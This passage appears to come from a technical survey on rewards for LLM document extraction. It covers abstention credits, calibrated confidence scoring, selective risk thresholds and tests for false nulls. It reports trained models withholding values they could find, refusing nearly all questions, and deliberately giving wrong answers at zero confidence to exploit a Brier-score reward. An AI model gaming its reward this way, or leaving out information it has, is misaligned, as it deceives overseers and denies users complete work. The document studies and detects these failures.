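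The weakness of this reward is that it doesn't penalize a wrong value when the document contains the right one. Extractor A's subtotal earns 0, the same as a null. If the model is 95% sure that a total is present, returning a candidate has a higher expected reward than returning null whenever the candidate has more than a 4% chance of being right. For a field with a 60% chance of being present, the threshold is 32%.

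The team first fine-tuned two Qwen models on worked examples, then applied GRPO with this reward. They report F1 and precision, from which recall can be estimated. All figures are percentages.

| Model and stage | Precision | Recall (estimated) | F1 | Line-item recall (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, supervised | 81.3 | 73.5 | 77.2 | 62.2 |
| 4B, supervised then GRPO | 86.9 | 70.5 | 77.9 | 53.2 |
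| 8B, supervised | 83.2 | 72.3 | 77.4 | 57.6 |
| 8B, supervised then GRPO | 87.9 | 72.5 | 79.5 | 54.5 |

The reward reduced invented values. In the larger model, false invoice numbers fell from 398 to 142. But the smaller model's recall fell by about three points, and by nine points on line items. One likely reason is that the whole list of line items counts as one field out of 19, so missing half of it lowers the reward very little. After training, the smaller model's most common error was omitting information (849 cases), compared with 248 cases of invented values.

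A third model, with two billion parameters, did much worse: its F1 dropped from 65.0% to 44.7% after GRPO. The reward rose at first, then fell sharply around step 220 as the model moved far from its starting point. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's small size.

Their ablation compared training stages. Using both stages gave the smaller model its best scores for reading text and normalising formats. GRPO alone did best on fields that require inference, such as the currency implied by an address. They did not test whether the reward values of 0.3 and −0.5 are better than others.

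Under GRPO, the gap between those two numbers matters more than their individual values. A reward of 0.3 for a true null and a penalty of 0.5 for an invention have the same effect as no reward and a penalty of 0.8. The reward for true nulls does change the average score of a blank form, so it affects comparisons between models and how the reward curve looks.

When a document contains nothing to extract, the reward can score the output as a whole. *AgenticOCR* gives 1 point for returning no boxes on such a page and 0 for returning any. About a fifth of its training examples are of this kind, so the model trains on pages both with and without something to extract.

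### Adjusting the credit as refusals change

A fixed credit for abstaining can be too high at the start of training, when the model is often wrong. *To Answer or to Abstain* tested this with a seven-billion-parameter model that searches Wikipedia. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one 0 and a refusal 0.05. When training skipped an initial supervised stage, the model refused 99.9% of questions.

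The paper's own method, AWA-RL, sets the credit separately for each question. Before training for abstention, a version of the model that always answers attempts the question several times to estimate *p*, its chance of being right. The credit for refusing is then

1 − *p*^γ

where the formula treats any *p* below 0.05 as 0.05. The paper calls γ the "courage" factor. With γ = 0.2, refusing earns 0.45 on a question that the model almost never gets right, 0.21 on one it gets right 30% of the time and 0.02 at 90%. Refusing pays if *p* is below about 25%. With γ = 1, it pays below 50%.

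The method also compares the share of refusals in each batch with the share implied by these estimates. If the model refuses too often, the method lowers the credit, down to −1 when the model refuses everything. If the expected share is 25% and the actual share is 50%, a credit of 0.21 becomes a penalty of 0.19. If the actual share is only 12.5%, the same credit rises to 0.61.

The table shows averages over three benchmarks, in percent, for models that had a supervised stage first.

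| Credit for refusing | Correct answers | Refusals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 1.2 | 55.9 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 23.9 | 64.9 |
| Adjusted, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 19.2 | 66.2 |
| Adjusted, γ = 1 | 45.8 | 38.3 | 73.8 |

The adjusted credit with γ = 0.2 produced more correct answers and higher precision than the fixed credit. The experiments cover one model and one kind of task, and the method needs an extra pass over the training questions.

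*TIAR* (2026) estimates difficulty during training from the outputs in each group that attempt an answer. The credit for abstaining is 1 when all the attempts fail, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. Abstaining has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is below 50%, the same threshold as with a fixed credit of 0 and a penalty of 1 for errors. The varying credit gives the model a stronger incentive to answer very easy questions and abstain on very hard ones.

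Neither formula should be used directly as an extraction reward, because a model that often misreads purchase order numbers would be rewarded for leaving the field blank even when the number is in the document. A better target for the null rate is the share of documents that lack the field. If 40% of invoices lack the number and the model returns null for 60%, the reward can penalize nulls in that field more heavily. Matching the overall rate isn't enough, because the model could still return null for the wrong invoices. The adjustment also has to start early, while some outputs in each group still contain values.

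### From costs to a reward

The simplest way to choose the reward values is to start from what each error costs. Suppose 60% of a company's invoices contain a purchase order number. If the extractor omits one, a clerk has to look it up, which costs $2 in time. An invented number costs $6 to trace and remove. If the invoice has a number but the extractor returns a different one, the clerk has to do both, which costs $8.

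Suppose $2 equals 1 point and a correct value earns 1 point. A false null costs $2 more than a correct value, so it earns 0. A wrong value costs $8 more than a correct value, so it earns −3. When the number is absent, an invented value has to score 3 points less than a true null. If a true null earns 0.3, an invented value earns −2.7.

Returning a candidate then scores better on average than leaving the field empty when the candidate's chance of being right is above 75%. The plain penalty rule has the same threshold when λ, the penalty for an invention divided by the penalty for an omission, is 3. The 60% does not affect the threshold, but it does affect the average score of a model that never fills the field, which is 0.3 × 40%, or 0.12 points per invoice.

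Now suppose the company has 1,000 invoices of three kinds:

| Invoices | Candidate is right | Another number is right | No number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 with a clear label | 480 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 with an ambiguous "Order no." | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 400 with no label | 20 | 30 | 350 |

Only the first kind has a candidate with more than a 75% chance of being right. The next table compares four policies.

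| Policy | Cost of errors | Average reward | F1 | F-beta, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fill the field | $1,200 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Fill it when the label is clear | $360 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Also fill it when the label is ambiguous | $560 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Always fill it | $2,800 | −0.68 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The cost-based reward ranks the policies in the same order as the costs. F1 is slightly higher for the policy that fills the ambiguous invoices, which costs an extra $200. The ReceiptBench values would also score that policy higher. F-beta with β = 0.5 is highest for the cheapest policy here, but its threshold would change with the extractor's score.

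Training may not reach the best policy even if the reward ranks the policies correctly. A model that starts by filling the field on every invoice averages −0.68, compared with 0.12 for never filling it, so it is at risk of the collapse that Che and colleagues describe. Supervised training on examples with and without the number, before reinforcement learning, would reduce that risk.

#### An allergy and a fax number

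The same calculation gives very different rewards for two fields on a medical referral form. If the model leaves out an allergy, the omission could lead to a dangerous prescription, while an invented allergy might rule out a suitable drug until someone checks. If it leaves out a fax number, someone can look it up in a minute, but a wrong number could send a patient's records to a stranger.

For example, the penalty might be 20 units for omitting an allergy and 5 for inventing one, but 1 for omitting a fax number and 9 for inventing one. These values are illustrative, and a clinic would have to set its own.

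| | Allergy | Fax number |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 20 | 1 |
| False null | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong or invented value | −5 | −9 |
| True null | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum chance of being right | 20% | 90% |

A single λ for the whole form would be wrong for at least one of these fields. A λ of 9 would make the model withhold an allergy with an 85% chance of being right, and a λ of 0.25 would make it return a fax number with a 25% chance.

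If the two fields' rewards were added together, the allergy would influence training more than the fax number. When half the outputs in a group find the allergy and half return null, the allergy rewards alone have a standard deviation of 10, so a correct fax number raises an output's advantage by only about 0.1. Dividing all the allergy rewards by 5 gives the fax number more influence and keeps the allergy field's 20% threshold.

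With a threshold of 20%, some of the allergies returned will also probably be wrong. It would be safer to let the model mark a doubtful allergy as "uncertain" and send it to a clinician. Kim and colleagues' malware reward similarly gives a "suspected" status a recall credit of 0.10 when there is strong evidence of a value that the model cannot recover. The credit has to stay small, or the model could earn points by marking every field as uncertain.

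## Training a confidence score and withholding values only in use

The rewards for completeness all let the model decide during training whether to fill a field, so a badly chosen penalty can still teach it to return null. Che and colleagues instead propose requiring the model, during training, to give its best answer to every question, along with a confidence between 0 and 1. Once the system is in use, software withholds any answer whose confidence is below a threshold.

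An extraction team could then change the threshold without retraining the model, and set it at 20% for an allergy and 90% for a fax number. If a threshold proved too strict, the team could still recover the withheld candidates.

### Why an honest confidence scores best

This works only if the model can't gain by overstating or understating its confidence. A proper scoring rule has this property, because the average score is best when the reported confidence equals the actual chance of being right. The best-known example is the Brier score:

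(Y − c)²

Here Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, c is the reported confidence, and lower scores are better.

Suppose a candidate due date has a 70% chance of being right. Reporting a confidence of 0.7 gives a squared error of 0.09 if the date is right and 0.49 if it is wrong, which averages 0.21. Reporting 1 would average 0.30, and reporting 0.5 would average 0.25. Using the absolute difference between Y and c instead would teach the model to exaggerate its confidence, because reporting 0.7 would average 0.42 and reporting 1 only 0.30.

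### Why correct answers need their own reward

The Brier score has a loophole when the model also chooses the answer. A model that writes "Unknown" and reports a confidence of 0 gets a perfect score, because it correctly predicted that its answer was wrong. In their August 2026 paper, Che and colleagues therefore add a reward for being correct:

reward = α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

If the answer has probability *q* of being right and the model reports *q* as its confidence, the expected reward is 1 + *q*² − (1 − α)*q*. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 always earns 1. The table compares the two rewards.

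| Chance of being right | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 1.36 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

The model gains by getting a question wrong on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − α, which is 50% when α = 0.5. Accuracy therefore falls first on hard questions.

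Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, saw this happen in a three-billion-parameter model. (This is not the Tan of the DocRED study.) The questions came with source passages, but the researchers had removed some of them. The table gives accuracy in percent, with each reward converted to its equivalent α.

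| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Brier score only (α = 0) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| α = 0.5 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| α = 1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |

With α = 0.5, the model lost more than half of its accuracy on the hard questions and about a sixth on the easy ones. The same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of maths problems but did little harm on another.

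At α = 1, a model no longer gains reward by failing on purpose, but if it is nearly always wrong, the reward gives it little incentive to improve. Going from a 0% to a 1% chance of being right adds only 0.0001 to the expected reward, compared with 0.0101 at α = 2. Che and colleagues therefore require α to be greater than 1. Training at exactly 1 has worked in Tan and colleagues' experiment and in an earlier one in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), so the stricter condition is best seen as a safety margin for very hard questions.

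### What the training achieved

Che and colleagues tested α = 2 on the same mix of easy and hard questions that had made their models stop answering, and they applied a threshold of 0.818 in use. The table shows the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which they trained three times.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.47 | 0.78–0.81 |
| Accuracy | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Brier score | 0.27 | 0.22 |

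The paper links the starting coverage to the easy questions, which the model already answered correctly more than 90% of the time, so the starting accuracy of 0.43 must refer to a wider set of questions. A shorter run with a different optimiser raised coverage only to about 0.60. The seven-billion-parameter model ended with coverage of 0.98, accuracy of 0.94 and a Brier score of 0.05, but this was a single run.

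Che and colleagues trained a probe, a small linear function that estimates confidence from the model's internal state after the prompt. They did not test written confidence. Because the probe runs before the model answers, it estimates whether the model can answer the question, not whether a particular answer is right. An extractor would need an estimate for each field.

Damani and colleagues trained a model to write its confidence as a number, using α = 1. On questions like those in training, its calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training for correctness. Accuracy was about the same (62.1% versus 63.0%). On six other datasets, the calibration error was still 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. An extractor trained on invoices would therefore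 need a new calibration check before anyone trusted its confidence on contracts.

Che and colleagues' explanation for why this avoids the collapse is that the push on the confidence is proportional to *q* − c. It stays strong when the model is far too cautious, whereas the push towards answering fades once a model has stopped answering. Two details could bring the problem back:

- **Applying the threshold during training.** In a simulation where every confidence below 0.75 earned the same score, the learned confidence got stuck at 0.7499.
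- **Writing the confidence as text.** The push can then fade near zero, because the model rarely produces the higher numbers. Che and colleagues consider this harmless for models that start out overconfident, but an extractor that has already learned to leave fields blank may not.

They also advise against dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, because this slightly distorts the score.

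Using a threshold still loses some correct answers. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained a probe to predict whether a model's solution to a maths problem would be correct, and stopped the solution when the estimate fell below a threshold. On difficult problems, one model's accuracy rose from 16% to 64% on the problems it answered when it abstained on 90% of them. Out of 100 problems, it would answer about six correctly instead of 16.

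### A proposed record for fields that may be absent

If an invoice has no purchase order number, no candidate is correct, so the confidence in any candidate should be close to zero. The same is true if the number is on the page but unreadable. A single score would not distinguish these cases, although the first should produce a null and the second should be sent to a person who can look at the page. Tan and colleagues leave open a similar question about whether a model that lacks the necessary information should report this with full confidence or guess with almost none.

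One solution is to ask for both judgments. The design below is a proposal, which none of these studies tested. For each field, the model gives a candidate, the probability that the document contains a value, and the probability that the candidate is correct:

```json
"purchase_order_number": {
  "candidate": "S-88213",
  "probability_present": 0.60,
  "probability_correct": 0.50
}
```

These numbers imply a 50% chance that the candidate is right, a 10% chance that the document contains a different number, and a 40% chance that it contains none. The probability that the candidate is right cannot exceed the probability that the document contains a number, so a script can reject records that break this rule.

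Software then chooses the cheapest action. Take the company that loses $2 when the model omits a purchase order number, $6 when it invents one, and $8 when it returns the wrong one. Suppose a clerk can check a flagged field for $0.50 and always gets it right. The table applies these costs to the company's three kinds of invoices.

| Invoice | Present | Correct | Cost of returning the value | Cost of null | Cost of review | Action |
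|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear label | 0.98 | 0.96 | $0.28 | $1.96 | $0.50 | Value |
| Ambiguous "Order no." | 0.60 | 0.50 | $3.20 | $1.20 | $0.50 | Review |
| No label | 0.125 | 0.05 | $5.85 | $0.25 | $0.50 | Null |

The total cost for the company's 1,000 invoices is $290, compared with $360 for the best policy without review. An unreadable number might have a 0.97 probability of being present and a 0.05 probability of being correct. A null would then cost $1.94 on average, so the field would go to a clerk.

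The reward for each field could be

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)² + 1 − (P − π)²

where π is the reported probability that the field is present, and P is 1 if the document contains a value and 0 if it does not. The new term needs no bonus like α, because the model can't change what the document contains. As with any reward based on an answer key, training should skip fields with unverified nulls.

One drawback of this design is that the model must invent a candidate when a field is absent, so the candidate must not reach the database unless the software has accepted it. The record also triples the number of values in the output, which is a reason to reserve it for important fields. It doesn't fit lists well either, because the probability that line items are present doesn't indicate whether 15 of them are missing.

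### Confidence from outside the model

A team that can't retrain its extractor could estimate confidence separately. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), Jin, Wang and colleagues at the Singapore bank OCBC tested two models on invoices and order forms. They measured how often a correct value got a higher confidence score than a wrong one, which would be 0.5 by chance. The models' stated confidence scored only 0.55 to 0.74. Asking five times and using the agreement between answers as the confidence score was no better, because the models often repeated the same wrong value.

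Jin and colleagues then trained a small separate model on other evidence, such as whether the text was legible, whether the value was in its usual place on the page, and whether a second extractor returned the same value. This raised the score to between 0.91 and 0.99. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) likewise found that the text-recognition software's confidence was a better guide than the probabilities the language model gave its own words. The paper's explanation is that the model can give a misread number a very high probability.

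Most of this evidence depends on having a value to examine, so it can't be used to estimate the probability that a field is present. That estimate has to come from a search of the document or from a model trained on verified nulls.

### Limiting errors among accepted values

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends choosing the confidence threshold for withholding values on one set of documents, testing it once on another, and always reporting coverage alongside accuracy.

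Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, examines what such a threshold can guarantee. The system accepts some values automatically and sends the rest to review, with a limit on the share of accepted values that are wrong. A common method picks the lowest threshold for which

(1 + errors) ÷ (1 + accepted values)

is within the limit on a set of labelled documents. With a limit of 10% and 200 accepted values, 19 errors would pass and 20 would not.

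Gurram tested this on 13,859 values that Claude Sonnet 5 extracted from 800 receipts, of which only 49.0% were correct, and on a smaller set of 6,901. Each test repeatedly split the receipts into one half for choosing the threshold and another for checking it. The method failed in three ways:

- **Errors cluster within documents.** A badly scanned receipt can spoil many fields at once, so the labelled values carried only about half as much information as their number suggested. On the smaller set, the error rate averaged 10.5% and exceeded the limit in half of the splits.
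- **The score and the threshold used the same data.** A flexible scoring model looked better on the values it had trained on than on new ones. It accepted 41.6% of values, but 12.7% of those were wrong, and it broke the limit in 95% of splits. Using separate documents for the two steps reduced coverage to 26.6% and the error rate to 9.2%.
- **Too many values had the same score.** A software fault had set one source of evidence to zero for every field, leaving only 257 distinct scores. A threshold must accept or reject all values with the same score, and the smallest group it could accept had an error rate of 11.4%. Written confidence is prone to this problem too, since Claude Haiku 4.5 used only 13 different numbers.

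Stronger guarantees meant accepting fewer values. The table shows results on the full set with a 10% limit, in percent.

| Guarantee | Coverage | Errors among accepted values | Splits over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average, flexible score | 31.8 | 9.6 | 47.5 |
| On average, simple score | 21.2 | 9.5 | 35 |
| With 90% confidence, if fields are independent | 17.1 | 6.8 | 3 |
| The same, adjusted for clustering | 14.0 | 5.1 | 0 |
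| With 90% confidence, if documents are independent | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

A guarantee that holds on average is weak for a company that chooses its threshold once, since almost half of the splits in the top row exceeded the limit. Only the method in the bottom row relies on an assumption that suits documents, and it accepted no values in 19 of the 40 splits. This method also limits the average error rate per document, which is not quite the same as the share of all accepted values that are wrong.

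Coverage is low partly because the extractor was often wrong. Even a perfect score could accept only about 54% of these values before errors reached 10%. On a set of forms where 67.6% of values were correct, the flexible score accepted 49.1%. Jin and colleagues report 49% to 72% on their documents at the same error limit. The true error rate may also be lower than the table shows, because the automatic labels marked some correct values as wrong. When people checked 149 accepted values from the receipts, they found only two mistakes.

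### Why false nulls need a separate limit

A limit on the error rate among accepted values does not restrict how many values a system leaves out. Suppose 600 of 1,000 invoices contain a purchase order number. The system accepts 200 numbers, of which 190 are correct and ten are invented. The error rate is 5%, within a 10% limit. If the system stores null for the other 800 invoices, 410 of those nulls are false. A stricter threshold would lower the error rate further and create more false nulls.

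The guarantee assumes that a person reviews everything the system doesn't accept. Even then, a field the extractor itself left empty may never reach the reviewer, because it has no value to score. Gurram counts omissions separately, and Jin and colleagues score only values the extractor returned.

With the three-part record, a team could set a second limit for nulls. The system would accept a null only if the probability that the field is present is below a threshold, which the team would choose by counting false nulls on fully checked documents. Under the same formula, a limit of 2% requires at least 49 accepted nulls with no mistakes. The safe number is higher because several invoices from one supplier may share the same mistake.

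As with answer keys, the system can lose most of the values in a rarely filled field and still have a low error rate among nulls. For such fields, the limit has to apply to the share of existing values that the system loses.

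## Finding under-extraction during training and before release

To enforce a limit on lost values, a team has to measure how many the system loses, both during training and before release. The mean reward doesn't show this, since it can rise while a model stops answering. The team has to start measuring early, because the models Che and colleagues trained had almost stopped answering after ten steps.

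### Null rates and known prevalence

The easiest sign of under-extraction to measure is the null rate, the share of documents for which the model returns null in a given field. Software can calculate it for every training batch because it needs no answer key. Its baseline is the share of documents that really lack the field.

If a model returns null for a field more often than the field is actually missing, some of the nulls must be false. For example, if 5% of invoices lack a total and the model returns null for 12%, at least 7% of invoices have a false null.

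A null rate that matches the share of documents without the field is much less informative. The table shows a model's results on 1,000 invoices at two points in training. Of these invoices, 600 have a purchase order number.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Number present, value returned | 580 | 480 |
| Number present, null returned | 20 | 120 |
| Number absent, null returned | 380 | 280 |
| Number absent, value returned | 20 | 120 |
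| Null rate | 40% | 40% |
| False-null rate | 3.3% | 20% |
| Invented-value rate | 5% | 30% |

The null rate stays at 40%, exactly the share of invoices without a number, while both kinds of error grow sixfold. The reason is that

nulls = documents lacking the field + false nulls − invented values

so equal increases in the two errors cancel out. Averaging over fields can hide changes in the same way, if nulls become more common in one field and rarer in another.

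The comparison also depends on a reliable figure for prevalence, the share of documents that contain the field. *A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports prevalences ranging from 98.5% for termination terms to 23.0% for total contract value in the contracts used to develop its extraction model. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (Tekin, 2026) gives counts for 102 contracts from CUAD, a public set of commercial contracts with expert labels for 41 clause types. The two papers' figures for similar fields differ widely.

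| Field | Lincoln and colleagues | CUAD test contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Effective date | 95.4% | 69% |
| End or expiration date | 44.7% | 76% |
| Renewal term | 46.3% | 25% |
| Renewal notice period | 25.1% | 16% |

Slightly different definitions may explain part of this. Lincoln and colleagues also used model-written labels, and kept only contracts in which a first pass had found at least 22 of the 26 fields. Yet their published prevalences imply an average of at most 20.9 labelled fields per contract, even if the eight fields they don't list were always present. Either the first pass found values that weren't there, or a later quality filter removed real ones. If the filter removed real values, the published prevalences are too low, and a model with many false nulls would appear to have a normal null rate. A team should therefore measure prevalence on its own documents.

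### False nulls on documents that contain the value

A more direct measure is the false-null rate, which is how often the model leaves a field empty when the document is known to contain the value. The test documents can include copies with planted values, and a team can measure the rate on a fixed set every few training steps. Planted values tend to be easier to read than real ones, so the rate on real documents may be higher. The false-null rate also doesn't count wrong values, so a model can do well on it without extracting much correctly.

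*ContractEval* tested 19 models on CUAD's test contracts. The table shows how far F1 can diverge from the rate of false "no related clause" answers.

| Model | False "no related clause" | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 3.7% | 0.07 |
| GPT 4.1 | 7.1% | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 8B with reasoning | 11.0% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 8B without reasoning | 24.8% | 0.53 |
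| Qwen3 8B, compressed, without reasoning | 30.6% | 0.48 |

Gemma had a false-null rate of zero, meaning it never reported an existing clause as absent, but its F1 was among the lowest. GPT 4.1 had a higher false-null rate but more than three times Gemma's F1. Reasoning cut Qwen3 8B's false-null rate by more than half but hardly changed its F1.

*ContractEval* tested released models without training them, so its figures show how much under-extraction can exist before anyone applies a grounding reward. The paper suggests "laziness" or low confidence as the cause, but tested neither explanation.

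Yadav and Gurugubelli also used CUAD contracts to test four newer models, which missed between 4.5% and 18.0% of the clauses present, a narrower range. The two studies used different prompts, so we can't tell from them whether models have improved.

### Recall beside precision

Evaluations should report recall alongside grounded precision. Lincoln and colleagues compared five commercial models with their own, Olava Extract, on 24 contracts labelled by lawyers. Olava had the highest precision, 81.2%, and a recall of 87.4%. GPT-5.4 had the lowest precision, 68.6%, but found more of what the contracts contained, with a recall of 90.2%. All six models had higher recall than precision, so over-extraction was the larger problem on these contracts.

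Averages can hide a large gap between precision and recall. In the LlamaIndex benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash had 84.5% precision and 79.5% recall overall. On documents of more than fifty pages, its precision was still 83.7%, but its recall was only 26.5%. Only 20 of the 370 documents were that long, so they had little effect on the average.

The gap between precision and recall doesn't reveal documents for which a system returns nothing, because these score zero on both measures. Failed outputs therefore need to be counted separately. Datalab's system, for example, had a precision and a recall of 40.5% on the long documents, and it timed out on 23 documents in the whole benchmark.

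Recall can also decline at more ordinary document lengths. The older, smaller model that Tekin tested found 84.2% of the relevant passages in contracts of up to about 2,500 words and 76.1% in contracts of more than 10,500 words.

Results also need to be split by field type. In Yadav and Gurugubelli's tests, Llama 3.3 70B missed 18.0% of all clauses present but 52.8% of the numeric ones, such as liability caps.

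Output length is easy to plot during training, and a sudden fall suggests that the model has started leaving things out. But a long output is weak evidence of completeness. Tekin's model returned 30,464 passages from contracts that had 2,643 relevant ones, and still missed 471 of the relevant passages. Almost two thirds of its output came from questions about clauses that the contract didn't contain. Counting filled fields and list records is more useful than counting tokens, because a field takes up space in the JSON whether it holds a short value or null.

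### Requiring a value

These measures show that false nulls exist, but not whether the model withheld the value or failed to find it. A simple diagnostic is to rerun the same model on the same document with a schema that doesn't accept null in that field and a prompt requesting the best candidate and the passage that contains it.

If the forced value is correct, the model withheld something it could find. If it is wrong and the document is known to contain the value, the model probably failed to read or recognise it. On a document nobody has checked, a wrong value may also mean the field is absent.

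Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, used this approach on true/false questions. When "Unknown" was a third option, three models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, although every question had a definite answer. The researchers then removed the option and repeated the questions that the models had answered "Unknown". About 66% of the new answers were right, compared with 50% expected by chance. If the models could answer some of the repeated questions and guessed at random on the others, they could answer about a third of the repeated questions.

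Asking the models to explain the nulls would not have revealed this, because they attributed 94.6% to 100% of their abstentions to the question being unanswerable.

In extraction, a correct forced value is usually stronger evidence, since a model is unlikely to guess an invoice number correctly. Currency is an exception. If 90% of a company's invoices are in euros, a model that always writes "EUR" will be right on 90% of them. Deleting the currency from copies of the invoices and still requiring a value shows how often the model guesses correctly.

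Answering a question about one field is also easier than filling a schema with hundreds. The team should ask about the field alone a second time, with null allowed. If the model now returns the correct value, the size of the original task probably caused the null. If it still returns null, but gives the correct value when null is not allowed, it is leaving a field empty that it can fill.

The diagnostic is most informative when run both before and after training. Suppose the starting model returns 40 false nulls on 1,000 planted values and gives the correct value for 10 of them when forced to answer. After training, it returns 160 false nulls and gives the correct value for 120 of them when forced. Withheld values have risen from 10 to 120, but reading failures only from 30 to 40, so the reward is the likely cause. Che and colleagues' collapsed models were an extreme case of withholding,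 because they could still answer correctly when forced to.

A team that has confidence scores can measure the change more finely. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then went through them again with the option to abstain. A curve fitted to the results gave the confidence at which a model was equally likely to answer or abstain. If that point rises from 0.5 to 0.9 during an extractor's training, the model has become more likely to leave the field empty at the same confidence.

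### Changing the document

A paired test gives the model two versions of a document and checks whether the output changes as it should. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes the general method, in which a known relation between two inputs implies a relation between their outputs. The table lists four paired tests for a purchase order number.

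| Change to the invoice | Expected output for the field |
|---|---|
| Insert a number where there was none | Null becomes that number |
| Delete every mention of the number | The number becomes null |
| Replace the number with another | The new number |
| Reword an unrelated line | No change |

The other fields should stay the same in every test. For insertions and deletions, the model should pass only if its outputs for both copies in a pair are correct. A model that always returns null is correct on every copy without the number but fails every pair.

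Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, show why models need to be tested both with and without the correct answer available. They gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, with an option to abstain. In a second version, they replaced the correct answer with another wrong one. ChatGPT Astra abstained on about 74% of the questions without a correct answer, but also on 63.0% of the questions that had one, so the first figure alone could make its judgment look better than it was. Across the eight models, removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average. The models had no source documents, so extractors may respond more strongly when an answer is missing.

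Training can also weaken this response while ordinary accuracy improves. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to answer questions about scientific papers, with a larger model supervising the answers it wrote. They then tested it on several versions of each paper. The figures are percentages.

| | Before training | After training |
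|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original paper | 49.0 | 52.4 |
| Correct on a reworded paper | 48.7 | 51.9 |
| Correct after the key fact was changed | 44.5 | 39.2 |
| Abstained after the key fact was deleted | 22.0 | 14.4 |

A test on the original papers alone would have shown only the improvement. Here the model answered too often, while a grounding penalty might make a model answer too rarely. Paired tests can detect both errors, and the pairs can also be used for training. When Xu and colleagues trained the model on pairs of papers that supported different answers to the same question, its accuracy on the changed papers was 42.7%, and it abstained 19.1% of the time after deletion.

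The edited document must not contain a notice that something is missing. Andrew (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs*, tested whether two models would decline to state the order of two clinical events when a synthetic note didn't give it. Adding a notice of omission to otherwise unchanged notes cut the share that a small classifier answered from 100% to 3.4%. When an editor removed the evidence without adding a notice, the classifier answered all 81 notes, and its accuracy fell from 93.8% to 59.3%. The other model, a general language model, did better, answering 75.6% of the original notes and 27.7% of those from which the evidence was clearly gone. A deletion test that leaves "[REDACTED]" on the page may therefore measure only whether a model responds to the marker.

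Some failed pairs will be false alarms, for example because the edit left a second mention in place. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports about 560,000 paired tests on three language models, with an average failure rate of 18%, and warns that false alarms are hard to avoid. Someone should read a sample of the failures before attributing them to the model.

### How many planted values are enough

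Suppose a model returns no false nulls on 149 planted values. If its true false-null rate were 2%, the chance of such a clean result would be

0.98¹⁴⁹ = 0.049

or just under 5%, and with a higher rate it would be smaller still. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate on such cases is below 2%. The table gives the number of planted values needed for other limits.

| Limit on the false-null rate | With no false nulls | With one false null |
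|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The result applies only to cases like those tested, so a test on typed numbers in the header is weak evidence about handwritten ones in the margin. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, which 149 invoices from five suppliers would not be. If the team has used the same documents to choose between training runs, it needs new ones for the final test.

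Real documents alone rarely provide enough cases for every field. In CUAD's test set, only nine of the 41 clause types have at least 30 contracts with the clause and 30 without. Tekin's model invented nothing on the 19 contracts without a governing-law clause, but its true rate of invention could be as high as about 17%. At the prevalences that Lincoln and colleagues report, finding 149 contracts with a total value would mean searching about 650, and finding 149 without termination terms would mean searching almost 10,000. Planting or deleting values takes far less work for such fields.

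### Comparing models at equal coverage

If a trained model has higher precision but lower coverage than its starting model, it may have learned only to leave more fields empty. To check, the team can withhold the starting model's least confident values until both models fill the same number of fields, then compare the two models' precision.

| | Values returned | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
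| Starting model | 700 | 658 | 94% |
| Trained model | 500 | 485 | 97% |
| Starting model, 500 most confident values | 500 | 490 | 98% |

Training appears to have raised precision by three points, but applying a confidence threshold to the starting model would have raised it slightly more and kept the other 168 correct values available for review.

The ranking requires a confidence score that helps separate correct values from wrong ones, because withholding values at random would leave precision at about 94%. The comparison should also use equal coverage within each field. Otherwise one model could match the other's total coverage by filling easy fields and leaving difficult ones blank.

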